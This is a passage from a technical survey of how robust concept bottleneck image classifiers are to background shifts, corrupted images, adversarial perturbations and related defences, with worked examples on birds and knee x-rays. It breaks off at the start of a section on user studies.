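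Some properties hold by design for every image, so they don't need to be tested on a sample. For example, a score computed from a single 33-pixel patch cannot depend on anything outside that patch. But this guarantees only where the evidence came from. If the patch shows a wing, the encoder could still be responding to the texture of the feathers even though the score is named after their colour.

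The tests also measure different things, and *ConceptSMILE* (2026) notes that researchers often apply such measures separately rather than in a unified audit. Testing with nonsense words shows whether a model's accuracy depends on its list of concepts, but not which scores are wrong. Substituting the correct rule shows whether the scores work together as their names imply, but few real tasks have a known rule. Developers of annotation-free models would still have to annotate at least a sample of images to measure concept accuracy.

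For the knee model, a hospital could have radiologists mark the bone spurs on a few hundred x-rays, edit the spurs out, and check that the spur score falls while the other concept scores don't change. It would also need to add spurs to healthy knees, since a score can respond to a feature's removal and still rise for other reasons. The results would apply only to that version of the encoder and to x-rays like the ones tested.

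## Tests under changed backgrounds and damaged images

In 2020, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test whether a concept bottleneck makes a bird classifier rely less on the background. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of another place. In the training images, each species had its own randomly chosen kind of place. All the black-billed cuckoos, for example, appeared on forest paths. In the test images, the researchers shuffled the places, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead.

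| Model | Wrong species, ordinary photographs | Wrong species, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% |

The end-to-end network made the fewest mistakes on ordinary photographs and the most on TravelingBirds. This fits Koh and colleagues' argument that backgrounds are poor predictors of a concept many species share. If 40 of the 200 species have brown wings, then to predict "brown wing" from the background, a concept encoder would have to memorise 40 unrelated kinds of place, whereas an end-to-end network only has to associate forest paths with one species.

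An encoder can still memorise the places, because the majority vote gave every species a fixed set of concept labels, so each place determines all 112 labels. The encoders may have done this to some extent. They got about 7 percent of the concepts wrong on TravelingBirds, compared with about 3 percent on ordinary photographs, although the pasted pictures may also be harder to read. The models also got the species wrong almost half the time, which is too often to be useful to a birdwatcher.

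The comparison also leaves out the network that learned the concepts as a side task, which had beaten the joint CBM on ordinary photographs. Some of the advantage on TravelingBirds could therefore come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues call the test a toy experiment and expect a CBM to be more robust only when the label is more closely tied to the misleading feature than the concepts are.

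### Concepts that follow the shortcut

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a test in which that condition does not hold. Models must tell odd digits from even ones, but all the odd digits are green in the training images and all the even digits are green in the test images. Every model failed, including a new design that links its concepts by cause and effect. Colour was a clue to the concepts as well as the label, since a green digit in training had to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.

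Correcting the number raised the new design's accuracy to about 90 percent, the largest improvement of any model in the test. The new design had learned to use the number to determine odd or even, while the other models still linked colour to the answer. Its encoder had still learned the shortcut, but the bottleneck let a person correct the result.

A CBM can also do worse than a model without concepts. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, compared CBMs built on the image-text model CLIP with a linear probe, a single layer trained to predict the label directly from CLIP's internal values. They tested both on Waterbirds, where the model has to tell water birds from land birds. The background matches the kind of bird in the training images and changes in the test images. On images like those in training, a post-hoc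 CBM was right 97.8 percent of the time and the probe 97.4 percent. When the background changed, the CBM fell to 32.0 percent and the probe to 54.1 percent.

The CBM's accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so the background led it to the wrong answer. It had little else to use, because its concepts described land and water, and none described a bird in a way that could have helped. In TravelingBirds, by contrast, all 112 concepts describe parts of birds.

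### One damaged photograph, followed through the model

Cameras also produce bad images of familiar scenes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) damaged photographs in ten ways, at five levels of severity. Motion blur, random noise, fog and JPEG compression came from a standard benchmark. They designed the other six to imitate faults such as dead pixels, missing scan lines and dirt on the lens. They tested a label-free CBM, a post-hoc CBM and DCBM, whose concepts are groups of similar fragments cut from training photographs. No part of any model was trained on damaged images.

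In all three models, CLIP turns the photograph into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a concept layer turns the embedding into concept scores. The models then standardise each score by subtracting the concept's average on clean images and dividing by its usual spread, and a linear label predictor adds up the results.

Zhang and colleagues switched off about 7 percent of the pixels at random in a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, which left the bird easy to recognise. DCBM's 2,048 concept scores have to add up to 1, so every score is tiny. The cockatoo's highest-ranked concept fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. But that concept's usual spread is only 0.00003, so its standardised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6. The concept then contributed much less to "cockatoo", and the model's answer changed to American egret, another white bird.

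Motion blur changed the same photograph's concept scores just as visibly, but the new contributions still produced the prediction "cockatoo". A user would have received a correct label with an explanation based on distorted scores.

At the highest severity, the top concept changed in 82 to 91 percent of ImageNet photographs, depending on the model, and in 89 to 100 percent of bird photographs. On average, fewer than two of the five highest-ranked concepts stayed in the top five. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70–75 percent to 27–35 percent. Random noise reduced accuracy the most, to 5–9 percent.

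An automatic alarm could easily miss this. In DCBM, the overall magnitude of the scores changed by less than 0.1 percent even at the highest severity, and their entropy hardly changed. An alarm would have to track the order of the concepts, but in normal use it would have no clean copy of the photograph for comparison.

### Whether the concept layer causes the damage

Zhang and colleagues stress that damaging an image changes the embedding much less than the concepts. On ImageNet, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a photograph and its damaged version never fell below 0.59. They conclude that the concept layer turns a moderate change into an almost complete reordering, but acknowledge that they didn't measure how much of the lost accuracy each step causes.

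Their own comparison with a linear probe helps answer this, because the probe uses the same embedding without any concepts. The figures below are averages over the ten kinds of damage at the middle level of severity.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, damaged | Birds, clean | Birds, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
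| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |

The probe beat every CBM on both clean and damaged images. On ImageNet, the probe lost 23 points to the damage and the CBMs lost between 22 and 25. Most of that loss must already be present in the embedding, whatever its cosine similarity, and the CBMs score lower on damaged images mainly because they already score lower on clean ones. On birds, the probe lost 22 points, while the CBMs lost 27, 35 and 41. The concept layer seems to add to the loss there, possibly because similar species differ only in details that the damage hides.

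Adding a concept layer doesn't always lower accuracy. Choi and colleagues ran a similar test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using a version of CLIP trained to resist small changes. In one CBM, an algorithm had chosen the concepts to maximise accuracy. That CBM classified about 90 percent of damaged images correctly, compared with 84 percent for the probe. Nobody had named those concepts in advance, though, and CBMs with named concepts scored slightly below the probe.

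### Dropping the least stable concepts

Some concepts move much more than others when an image is damaged. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a shift score for each concept k:

d_k = average of |score on the damaged image − score on the clean image|,

taken over many training images and every kind and level of damage. Most concepts moved little, and a minority moved several times as far. In DCBM, the stable concepts came mostly from large, sharp pictures of whole objects, and the unstable ones from thin, blurry slivers.

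The researchers removed the concepts with the highest shift scores and retrained the label predictor on clean images. At the middle level of severity, this raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet. On birds, the gains were 1.8 points for the post-hoc CBM, 3.2 for the label-free CBM and 9.5 for DCBM, which kept only a quarter of its concepts. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most half a point, except for the post-hoc CBM on birds, where it fell by 1.6 points. Removing the same number of concepts at random never helped.

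The choice of concepts also carried over to new kinds of damage, since the pruned models still beat the originals on a kind that the researchers had left out of the calculation. But even the largest gain, for DCBM on birds, recovers less than a quarter of what the model lost to the damage and leaves it about 15 points below the linear probe. For the other models and for ImageNet, pruning recovers less than a tenth.

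### Why correcting a damaged image can fail

A person's help should be most useful when an image is damaged, since a radiologist can often read a noisy x-ray that a model misclassifies. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that this help often fails in models whose predictions also use information outside the concepts, a problem they call leakage poisoning.

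An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A model computes the total z = 3 × spur + u − 2, where u is an unnamed number that the encoder takes directly from the x-ray. On clean x-rays, u is usually close to 0. If a radiologist marks a spur as present, the total is 1 and the probability of severe disease is 73 percent. In another x-ray, noise pushes u to −5, so when she marks the spur, the total is −4 and the probability is 2 percent. Her correction replaced the spur score but left u at −5. A strict CBM has no u, so marking the spur gives a total of 1 for both x-rays.

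Concept embedding models have the same weakness. Setting a concept to "present" selects the vector c⁺, but the network computed c⁺ from the noisy image.

In the main experiment, the researchers changed up to 10 percent of the colour values in each test image to their minimum or maximum. On birds, an ordinary CBM's accuracy fell from 71.0 to 14.4 percent. With every concept corrected, its accuracy was 98.0 percent on both clean and noisy images, because the label predictor then received the same input. A post-hoc CBM with an extra channel from the image reached 88.1 percent on clean images after full correction, but only 50.3 percent on noisy ones. The corrected values came from the vote for each species, which inflates the accuracies after correction but cannot explain the post-hoc CBM's gap between clean and noisy images.

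The strict CBM avoids this problem, but it still can't use any information missing from its concept list. With a quarter of the bird concepts, its accuracy on clean images was 56.5 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for a concept embedding model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted a model that uses extra information from familiar images and ignores it on unfamiliar ones.

### A gate on the extra information

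Their design, MixCEM, gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for present and one for absent, which are the same for every image. To each it adds a second vector computed from the image, multiplied by a factor that depends on the model's confidence:

c⁺ = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × vector from the image,

where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. If p is 0.95, the entropy is 0.29 and the model keeps 71 percent of the image's contribution. If p is 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 and it keeps only 3 percent. Noisy images tend to make the concept predictions less certain, so the gate closes and a correction selects a vector that is almost the same for every image.

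Training also prepares the model to work without the extra information. It randomly drops the image's contribution for some concepts, and an added loss penalizes wrong labels predicted from only the fixed vectors for the true concepts.

On noisy animal photographs with a short concept list, MixCEM was up to 48 percentage points more accurate than a concept embedding model after simulated human corrections. It also did better on blurred, shrunken and rotated images. The researchers wanted corrected models to be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that has only the corrected concepts. Among the models that use extra information, only MixCEM usually met this standard. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on a celebrity-face dataset, where the concept labels were unreliable.

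MixCEM is far from robust without expert corrections. With a quarter of the bird concepts and 5 percent noise, its accuracy was 29.7 percent, down from about 74.5 percent on clean images. A concept embedding model's accuracy was 24.1 percent with the same noise. Experts also can't correct a concept if the image is too damaged for them to recognise it.

The gate's formula creates another limit, because the gate stays open when a shortcut makes a concept prediction confident but wrong. The results on TravelingBirds fit this. With the full list of concepts and no corrections, MixCEM did worse than an ordinary CBM on the shuffled backgrounds, but with an incomplete list it did better than every other design. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed representations of concepts block information about the background, so a model that has all the concepts it needs may do better without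 any other information.

### Adapting a model after deployment

Post-hoc CBMs can face a mismatch between images before anyone uses them, because developers often learn a concept from one collection of images and apply it to another. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known result to bound the error this causes. The concept error on the new images is at most the sum of the error on the original images, a measure of how differently the model represents the two collections, and the combined error of the best single rule for both. They treat the last term as negligible because they assume that a concept such as "striped" means the same thing in both collections. A large difference between the collections is then a warning that the concept scores may be wrong.

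Test-time adaptation is meant to correct such a mismatch by adjusting the model to the images it is used on, without needing labels for them. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He and colleagues (2025) propose a method for medical images that needs no retraining. It looks for useful concepts that score too low and amplifies them, and for misleading concepts that score too high and masks them.

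Choi and colleagues adjust more of the model. Their method, CONDA, first gives each new image a provisional label from either CLIP, used without any training on the task, or a linear probe, whichever is more confident. It then adjusts the concept directions so that the scores for each provisional class resemble those seen in training, retrains the label predictor on the provisional labels, and adds a few new concepts to cover what the list lacks.

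The table shows accuracy on the changed images. The second column gives the better of the two opaque models that supply the provisional labels.

| Test images | Better opaque model | Post-hoc CBM, before → after | CBM with learned concepts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, changed backgrounds | 61.1% | 32.0% → 60.7% | 45.0% → 61.1% |
| MetaShift, changed surroundings | 94.7% | 84.5% → 93.7% | 90.5% → 93.8% |
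| CIFAR-10, damaged photographs | 84.1% | 82.6% → 84.4% | 89.8% → 85.1% |
| Camelyon17, medical images | 93.7% | 89.7% → 91.2% | 95.0% → 92.5% |

Every adapted CBM in the table ended up within 2.5 points of the opaque model, including the two that had started above it, as one would expect from training on another model's answers. On a version of CIFAR with 100 categories, the CBM with learned concepts stayed well above the opaque models, but adaptation lowered its accuracy slightly. CONDA therefore helps when a hospital already has a more robust black box to learn from, and the robustness then comes from the black box.

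The adapted explanations for Waterbirds are mixed. An automatic labelling method gave three of the five new concepts bird-related names (feathers, wings and beak). But land concepts had also begun to count in favour of "water bird", because water birds appeared on land in the new images. Choi and colleagues regard this as a sensible adjustment to the new data. It also means the model partly replaced one shortcut with its opposite, and would fail again if the backgrounds changed back.

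### Taking a shortcut off the list

A person who knows that beaches don't make a bird a water bird can delete a concept such as "beach" from the list. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to do this for two models trained on Waterbirds. One was a post-hoc CBM with named concepts, and the other was PIP-Net, which compares parts of an image with typical patches from the training images. The table gives accuracy on the group of birds that the model classifies least accurately, such as water birds on land.

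| Stage | Post-hoc CBM | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| After deleting the background concepts | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| After deleting them and retraining on the same images | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| After deleting them and retraining with CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Deleting concepts made the post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because it had only 10 to 30 concepts and had relied on the background instead of the useful ones. PIP-Net had 100 to 200, so it had more left to use. Ordinary retraining helped the post-hoc CBM only a little, because the background still predicted the label in the training images. The model replaced the deleted concepts "beach", "harbor" and "lake" with "water", and "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo".

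Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to find the images that teach the shortcut. Suppose a training set has 500 water birds, 475 of them on water and 25 on land, and 500 land birds with the opposite split. If someone shuffles the labels at random, about 250 birds of each kind will be on each background. CBDebug trains a small classifier to tell the real pairs of background and label from the shuffled ones, and turns its probability η that a pair is shuffled into a weight:

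weight = η / (1 − η).

For a water bird on land, η is 250 / (250 + 25) = 0.91 and the weight is 10. For a water bird on water, η is 250 / (250 + 475) = 0.34 and the weight is 0.53. The 25 birds on land now count as much as the 475 on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into low-weight images. For example, it might add bamboo to a photo of a water bird on water.

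The results for the post-hoc CBM varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Weighting alone did slightly better than the full method (55.6 percent). When a language model chose the concepts to delete, CBDebug reached 58.3 percent. On celebrity faces, it raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 8.7 to 51.3 percent but lowered average accuracy from 76.2 to 68.7 percent.

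CBDebug works only if the shortcut has its own concept. If the encoder has learned to detect beaches under the name "webbed feet", a person reading the list of concepts has no reason to delete that one. The method also assumes that an unwanted concept is unwanted for every class, so it can't remove a shortcut that affects only one species.

### When a concept layer reduces reliance on a shortcut

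If a shortcut is known before training, a developer can estimate how much protection a concept layer is likely to give by comparing how well the shortcut predicts the label and how well it predicts the concepts. In an invented example, 60 percent of knees x-rayed at a specialist clinic have severe osteoarthritis, compared with 5 percent at an ordinary hospital. Every severe knee has a bone spur, and so do 40 percent of the others. Severe disease is then 12 times as common at the clinic, but spurs are less than twice as common (76 against 43 percent). Marks left by the clinic's scanner therefore predict severity much better than they predict spurs, so an encoder trained to predict spurs is more likely to use the bone itself than one trained to predict severity. If only severe knees had spurs, the marks would predict both equally well and the concept layer would offer no such protection.

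The concept list also has to contain enough real signs of the disease to determine the grade. Otherwise, training will favour whatever else predicts the grade, such as a concept that describes the background or information hidden in another concept's score. An extra channel from the x-ray to the label predictor causes the same problem, because the scanner's marks can reach the predictor through it even when every concept score is correct.

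Noise and blur make the concepts themselves harder to detect, rather than giving the model a misleading clue. A bottleneck doesn't prevent this, but it lets a person who can still read the image supply the missing concept values. This works provided that the label predictor depends on those values alone or that something like MixCEM's gate blocks its other inputs.

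## Tests with adversarial perturbations

An attacker chooses each change to an image for its effect, unlike noise and blur, which damage the image by accident. The attacker can try to change a CBM's label, its concepts, or both. The table uses the earlier example of a knee x-ray with a 75 percent probability of severe disease. The label predictor has weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a constant of −3. The scores after the attacks are invented.

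| | Narrowing | Bone spur | Sclerosis | Total z | Probability of severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original x-ray | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 75% |
| Label changed | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Concepts changed | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 75% |
| Both changed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.6 | 17% |

A strict CBM's label can change only if its concept scores change, but small shifts in several scores can be enough. In the second row, every concept score stays on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off, but the label still changes. In the third row, the model no longer detects the spur and now detects sclerosis, but the total is unchanged.

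The attack in the third row doesn't harm someone who needs only the grade, and a hospital that monitors only grades won't notice it. A radiologist who relies on the explanation is worse off than with none, because she may treat a feature that isn't there. Correcting a false score can also move an accurate prediction towards the wrong answer. The spur is still missing from the scores, so if she spots the false sclerosis and sets it to 0, the total falls to 0.2 and the probability to 55 percent.

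### Attacks that leave the label alone

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, tested how easily an attacker who can read a model's parameters can change its concept scores without changing its prediction. In their example, the score for a bone spur on a knee x-ray jumps while the grade stays the same, which could lead to expensive drugs or even surgery for a problem that doesn't exist.

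They attacked CBMs for handwritten digits, birds and knees, using 500 test images from each dataset and skipping any the model already got wrong. The first attack tried to erase concepts one at a time. On knees, where concepts have graded values, a concept counted as erased if its value changed by more than 2.

| Model | Digits: concepts erased | Birds: concepts erased | Knees: concepts erased |
|---|---|---|---|
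| Joint CBM | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential CBM | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Joint CBM, defended | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid CBM, defended | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An attack that ignored the concept scores erased at most 4 percent of concepts, so the damage depends on targeting those scores. A second attack added false concepts. On birds, it added about one for every three original concepts and left more than 90 percent of the originals in place. A third attack erased and added concepts at the same time. For the joint bird model, only 20 percent of the concepts predicted before or after this attack were predicted both times.

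Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, probably because it ties them to features that predict the label. Most of their results fit this, but on the knee data, the third attack moved the concepts by an average of 1.06 in the sequential model and only 0.57 in the joint one.

The attacks were also fairly strong. They could change each pixel in the bird photographs by up to 0.2, which is 51/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the formulas assume. Bunzel's comparison of defended networks on CIFAR-10 allowed 8/255. The experiments show that an attacker can change the predicted concepts without changing the label, but the change needed may be larger than they suggest.

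The defence is adversarial training, with perturbations chosen to cause errors in the concept predictions instead of the label prediction. In the hybrid version, training updates only the encoder in the first half and the whole model in the second.

The defence made the models less accurate on unaltered images. The joint bird model's species error rose from 19 to 27 percent and its concept error from 13 to 19 percent. On knees, the error in the grade rose from 0.38 to 0.44, although the concept predictions became slightly more accurate. The bird model makes about 40 percent more species errors with the defence, though Sinha and colleagues describe the errors with and without it as similar.

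The results for the defended knee models are surprisingly good, since adversarial training seldom helps this much. Under the third attack, the average change in a concept fell from 0.57 to 0.006 for the joint model. A defence can look strong because it stops one attack method from finding harmful perturbations that still exist, so testing with other kinds of attack would be useful.

### Attacks on the label

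In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) tested attacks meant to change the predicted label. They compared sequential and joint concept bottleneck models (CBMs) with an end-to-end network built from the same layers, and the attacker knew every parameter.

On birds, the end-to-end network was the most accurate without an attack and under the weakest attacks, which changed each pixel by at most 0.001. Under stronger attacks, the sequential CBM was the most accurate. At a limit of 0.005, or slightly more than one shade out of 256 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the end-to-end network and 9.0 points more accurate than the joint CBM. On digits, where the attacks were much stronger, it was 3.7 points more accurate than the end-to-end network.

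Rasheed and colleagues measure a model's vulnerability by the size of its gradient. They attribute this result to the concept layer, which they argue makes the gradient smaller in a CBM by discarding irrelevant details. But they assume that the encoder discards the details an attacker would exploit, which is what they need to prove. An end-to-end network also has layers that could discard them. On digits, the CBMs' accuracy under attack rose and fell as the researchers added concepts, rather than improving steadily.

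The advantage disappeared when the researchers adversarially trained all the models. The end-to-end network then beat the CBMs on birds by about 9 points, and it also did better against attack strengths not used in training and against two other kinds of attack. A developer who expects attacks would probably use adversarial training, so the comparison between defended models matters more in practice, and in that comparison the bottleneck seems to reduce robustness.

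These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Sinha and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Sinha and colleagues held the label fixed and counted changes in the concepts, and they did not test an end-to-end network for comparison. Rasheed and colleagues counted wrong labels and did not report changes in the concepts. The limits on perturbation size in the attacks on bird images also differed by a factor of 40. A CBM's labels could well be more stable than an end-to-end network's under very small perturbations, even if larger perturbations easily change its predicted concepts.

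### Changing a generated bird

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, tried to settle the matter by testing both kinds of model on the same controlled changes. They used an image generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. At an intermediate step, the generator represents the picture as a set of concepts, with 15 for birds. The researchers could therefore change a picture's general appearance by adding random noise to the latent code, or redraw the bird with one feature changed by switching a concept between present and absent.

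An end-to-end network and a post-hoc CBM built on the same kind of network then classified the pictures. The main measure is the prediction flip rate, the share of pictures whose predicted label changes. The concept flip rate is the average number of the generator's concepts that change, and a third measure is how far the CBM's own concept scores move. Changes in the CBM's labels followed this third measure more closely than the concept flip rate, as one would expect if some concepts matter little to the label.

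| Change to the picture | Labels flipped, end-to-end network | Labels flipped, CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Slight noise in the latent code (size 0.05) | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Stronger noise (size 0.3) | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| One concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Five concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Ten concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The CBM's labels flipped more often at all nine strengths tested on birds, but the differences were small. Each was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even if the models were equally stable, nine independent tests would have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false positive, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the difference for five switched concepts was still significant. Even that result is shaky, because it rests on five samples of 200 pictures that could overlap.

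On RIVAL-10, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished categories, both models' labels changed in fewer than 1 percent of cases when the researchers switched fewer than ten of the 18 concepts, and in about 6 percent when they switched ten.

A classifier may be right to change its label. If a third of a bird's listed features change, the bird may now look like another species, and keeping the original label may be the mistake. The researchers had no independent label for the altered pictures. They used only pictures on which the two models had originally agreed, and treated the shared answer as correct. The flip rates therefore measure how sensitive the models are, not how often they are wrong.

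### A guarantee from random noise

Testing samples can't rule out a harmful change that nobody tried. Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no change up to a certain size will alter the model's answer. It adds random noise to the latent code many times, classifies each resulting picture and returns the most common label. If that label has a large majority, a small shift in the code can't change the result, because the shifted code produces mostly the same noisy pictures.

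Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The vote is certain not to change for any shift in the code shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The length of a shift is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

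Suppose σ is 0.10, one species gets 90 percent of the votes and the runner-up gets 5 percent. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64, so R = 0.05 × 2.92 = 0.146. If the vote were 60 to 30 percent, R would be only 0.039. In this study, the program estimates the probabilities from only 1,000 samples, so it uses cautious values and the guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the original model's single answer.

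At σ = 0.10, the end-to-end network's vote matched the reference label for 81.7 percent of the bird pictures, and its average R was 0.103. The CBM's vote matched for 77.2 percent, and its average R was 0.092. Increasing the noise to σ = 0.30 raised the average R for both models but lowered accuracy to 62.4 percent for the end-to-end network and 57.1 percent for the CBM.

A similar method randomly switches concepts and guarantees that the vote will not change under up to a certain number of further switches. On birds, this number averaged below 0.01 for both models, so almost no picture had a guarantee against even one switch. On RIVAL-10, the average was about three for each model at the highest noise level.

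### Attacks through the generator

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used an attack program to search for the most damaging changes. The table shows accuracy on generated birds after this attack, with and without smoothing.

| Target and strength of attack | End-to-end network | CBM | End-to-end, smoothed | CBM, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code, 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Latent code, 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
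| Concepts, 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Concepts, 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The CBM did better against attacks on the latent code and worse against attacks on the concepts. The researchers think the bottleneck dampens changes in appearance but also gives an attacker a new target. The percentages have no error ranges. They are all multiples of half a point, which suggests the test used about 200 pictures, so the 3-point gap in the last row would be only about six pictures. The other gaps are larger.

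Smoothing worked as a defence for both models. It did not reduce accuracy on unattacked pictures when the noise was in the latent code. When the noise was in the concepts, that accuracy fell from 100 to 88.5 percent for the end-to-end network and to 82.5 percent for the CBM.

This explains the earlier conflict only by analogy. Sinha and colleagues' attacks make the model misread an unchanged bird, whereas the generator changes the bird itself when it switches a concept. The researchers didn't attack pixels directly, and they say their results don't replace such tests. Results may differ on real photographs, and someone editing a photograph can make changes that the generator can't. The researchers tested only post-hoc CBMs, while both earlier studies trained the whole model on concepts.

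They also suggest that bottlenecks help most when the categories are similar. After they added ten similar categories to RIVAL-10, noise of size 0.3 changed 8.0 percent of the end-to-end network's labels and 6.1 percent of the CBM's. But when they repeated the test with a different underlying network, the CBM did worse, with 10.0 percent of its labels changed against 6.7 percent of the end-to-end network's. So a developer can't predict from the categories alone whether a bottleneck will help.

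### Making the label harder to move

In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) examined how far the scores in the concept layer alone must move before the label changes. For a linear label predictor, this is the distance from the scores to the predictor's decision boundary. In the knee example, z is 1.1 and the weight vector has length √(3² + 2² + 1²) = 3.74, so the distance is 1.1 / 3.74 = 0.29.

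Sridhar trained a CBM on 15 bird species with 312 concepts and found an average distance of 0.46. The proposed defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards larger distances.

| Weight on the defence | Species accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

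The paper's abstract gives an increase in distance to over 4,200 and an accuracy loss of at most 2.2 points, but no single model achieved both. The model with a distance of 4,249.58 lost more than 10 points, while the one that lost 2 points had a distance of 14.3.

The largest distances can't literally be the smallest changes in concept scores that alter the model's label. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 scores are at most √312 (about 17.7) apart. Replacing one bird's scores with those of a bird that the model assigns to another species always changes the label, so the smallest change that works must be below 17.7 for every bird. Either the formula misses the smallest change or the figures are on some other scale, so they are poor evidence of how much protection the defence gives.

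If large changes in the concept scores no longer alter the label, a radiologist's corrections won't alter it either, which conflicts with the main reason for using a CBM. Sridhar reports no test of corrections.

An attacker would normally have to alter the image to change the concept scores. Sridhar argues that larger changes in the scores require larger changes in the pixels, because the encoder can magnify a change by at most some factor L. If L is 100, moving the scores by 2 requires a pixel change of length at least 0.02. The argument is correct, but the bound is weak if L is large, and the paper doesn't report L.

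### Keeping the label right when a concept is wrong

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) try to keep the label correct even when an attacker changes some of the concepts. Their label predictor calculates the label probabilities for every combination of concept values, weights them by the probability of that combination and adds them up. They prove that an attack can shift the label probabilities by no more than the sum of its shifts in the individual concept probabilities. For example, an attack that moves 5 percent of the probability for shape and 10 percent for colour can move at most 15 percent among the labels. The proof assumes that the concepts are independent once the image is known.

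Their defence resembles a code that can correct typing errors. Suppose a no-entry sign is "red, circle, slash" and every other sign differs from it in at least three concepts. If an attack turns "red" into "blue", the result differs from a no-entry sign in one concept and from every other sign in at least two. The defended model therefore counts it towards "no entry". If the closest two classes differ in d concepts, the method can tolerate

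r = (d − 1) / 2, rounded down,

wrong concepts. It tolerates one when d is 3 and two when d is 5.

In one test, the models had to add up five handwritten digits, with each digit serving as a concept. An attack that changed each pixel of one digit by at most 0.11 reduced the undefended model's accuracy to below 40 percent, while the defended model stayed above 80 percent. Without an attack, both were more than 99 percent accurate.

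But the researchers had restricted the images to combinations of digits that were far enough apart, and real classes may not be. For example, two knees of neighbouring grades can differ in a single concept, which makes d equal to 1 and leaves no room for error.

Concepts that occur together caused another problem. In a set of traffic signs where every diamond was white, attacking one concept also disturbed the encoder's predictions of the others. This could produce more concept errors than the method tolerates, and its advantage over ordinary CBMs shrank as attacks grew stronger. Adversarial training on one randomly chosen concept at a time reduced the effect on other concepts and made the labels more robust.

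The researchers also tried tolerating errors in all five digits. Every combination of digits then counted towards every class, so the model's output did not depend on the image, and accuracy was 29.9 percent with or without an attack. A measure of robustness therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

Even when the defence works, the user gets a correct label and a false concept. That may be good enough for a driver-assistance system that only needs to recognise the sign, but it puts a radiologist in the same situation that Sinha and colleagues created on purpose. An impossible combination, such as a blue no-entry sign, could at least serve as a warning. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for illogical behaviour of this kind as well as for wrong labels. Such a check would miss a false but plausible list of concepts, such as one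 that reports sclerosis instead of a spur in a severely arthritic knee.

None of these defences protects against an attacker who can tamper with the training data. Researchers have shown that such an attacker can use the concepts in that data to plant a hidden rule that makes the trained CBM misbehave when a chosen cue appears. Ordinary images lack the cue, so tests on them would probably not reveal the rule. A hospital that buys a CBM, or has an outside company label its x-rays, would also need to know who could have changed the concept labels.

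## Studies of people using concept-based models

Simulated corrections assume that the user checks every score and knows the right value. Real users may do neither, so experiments with people measure how much of the simulated benefit remains.

### What a user study has to compare

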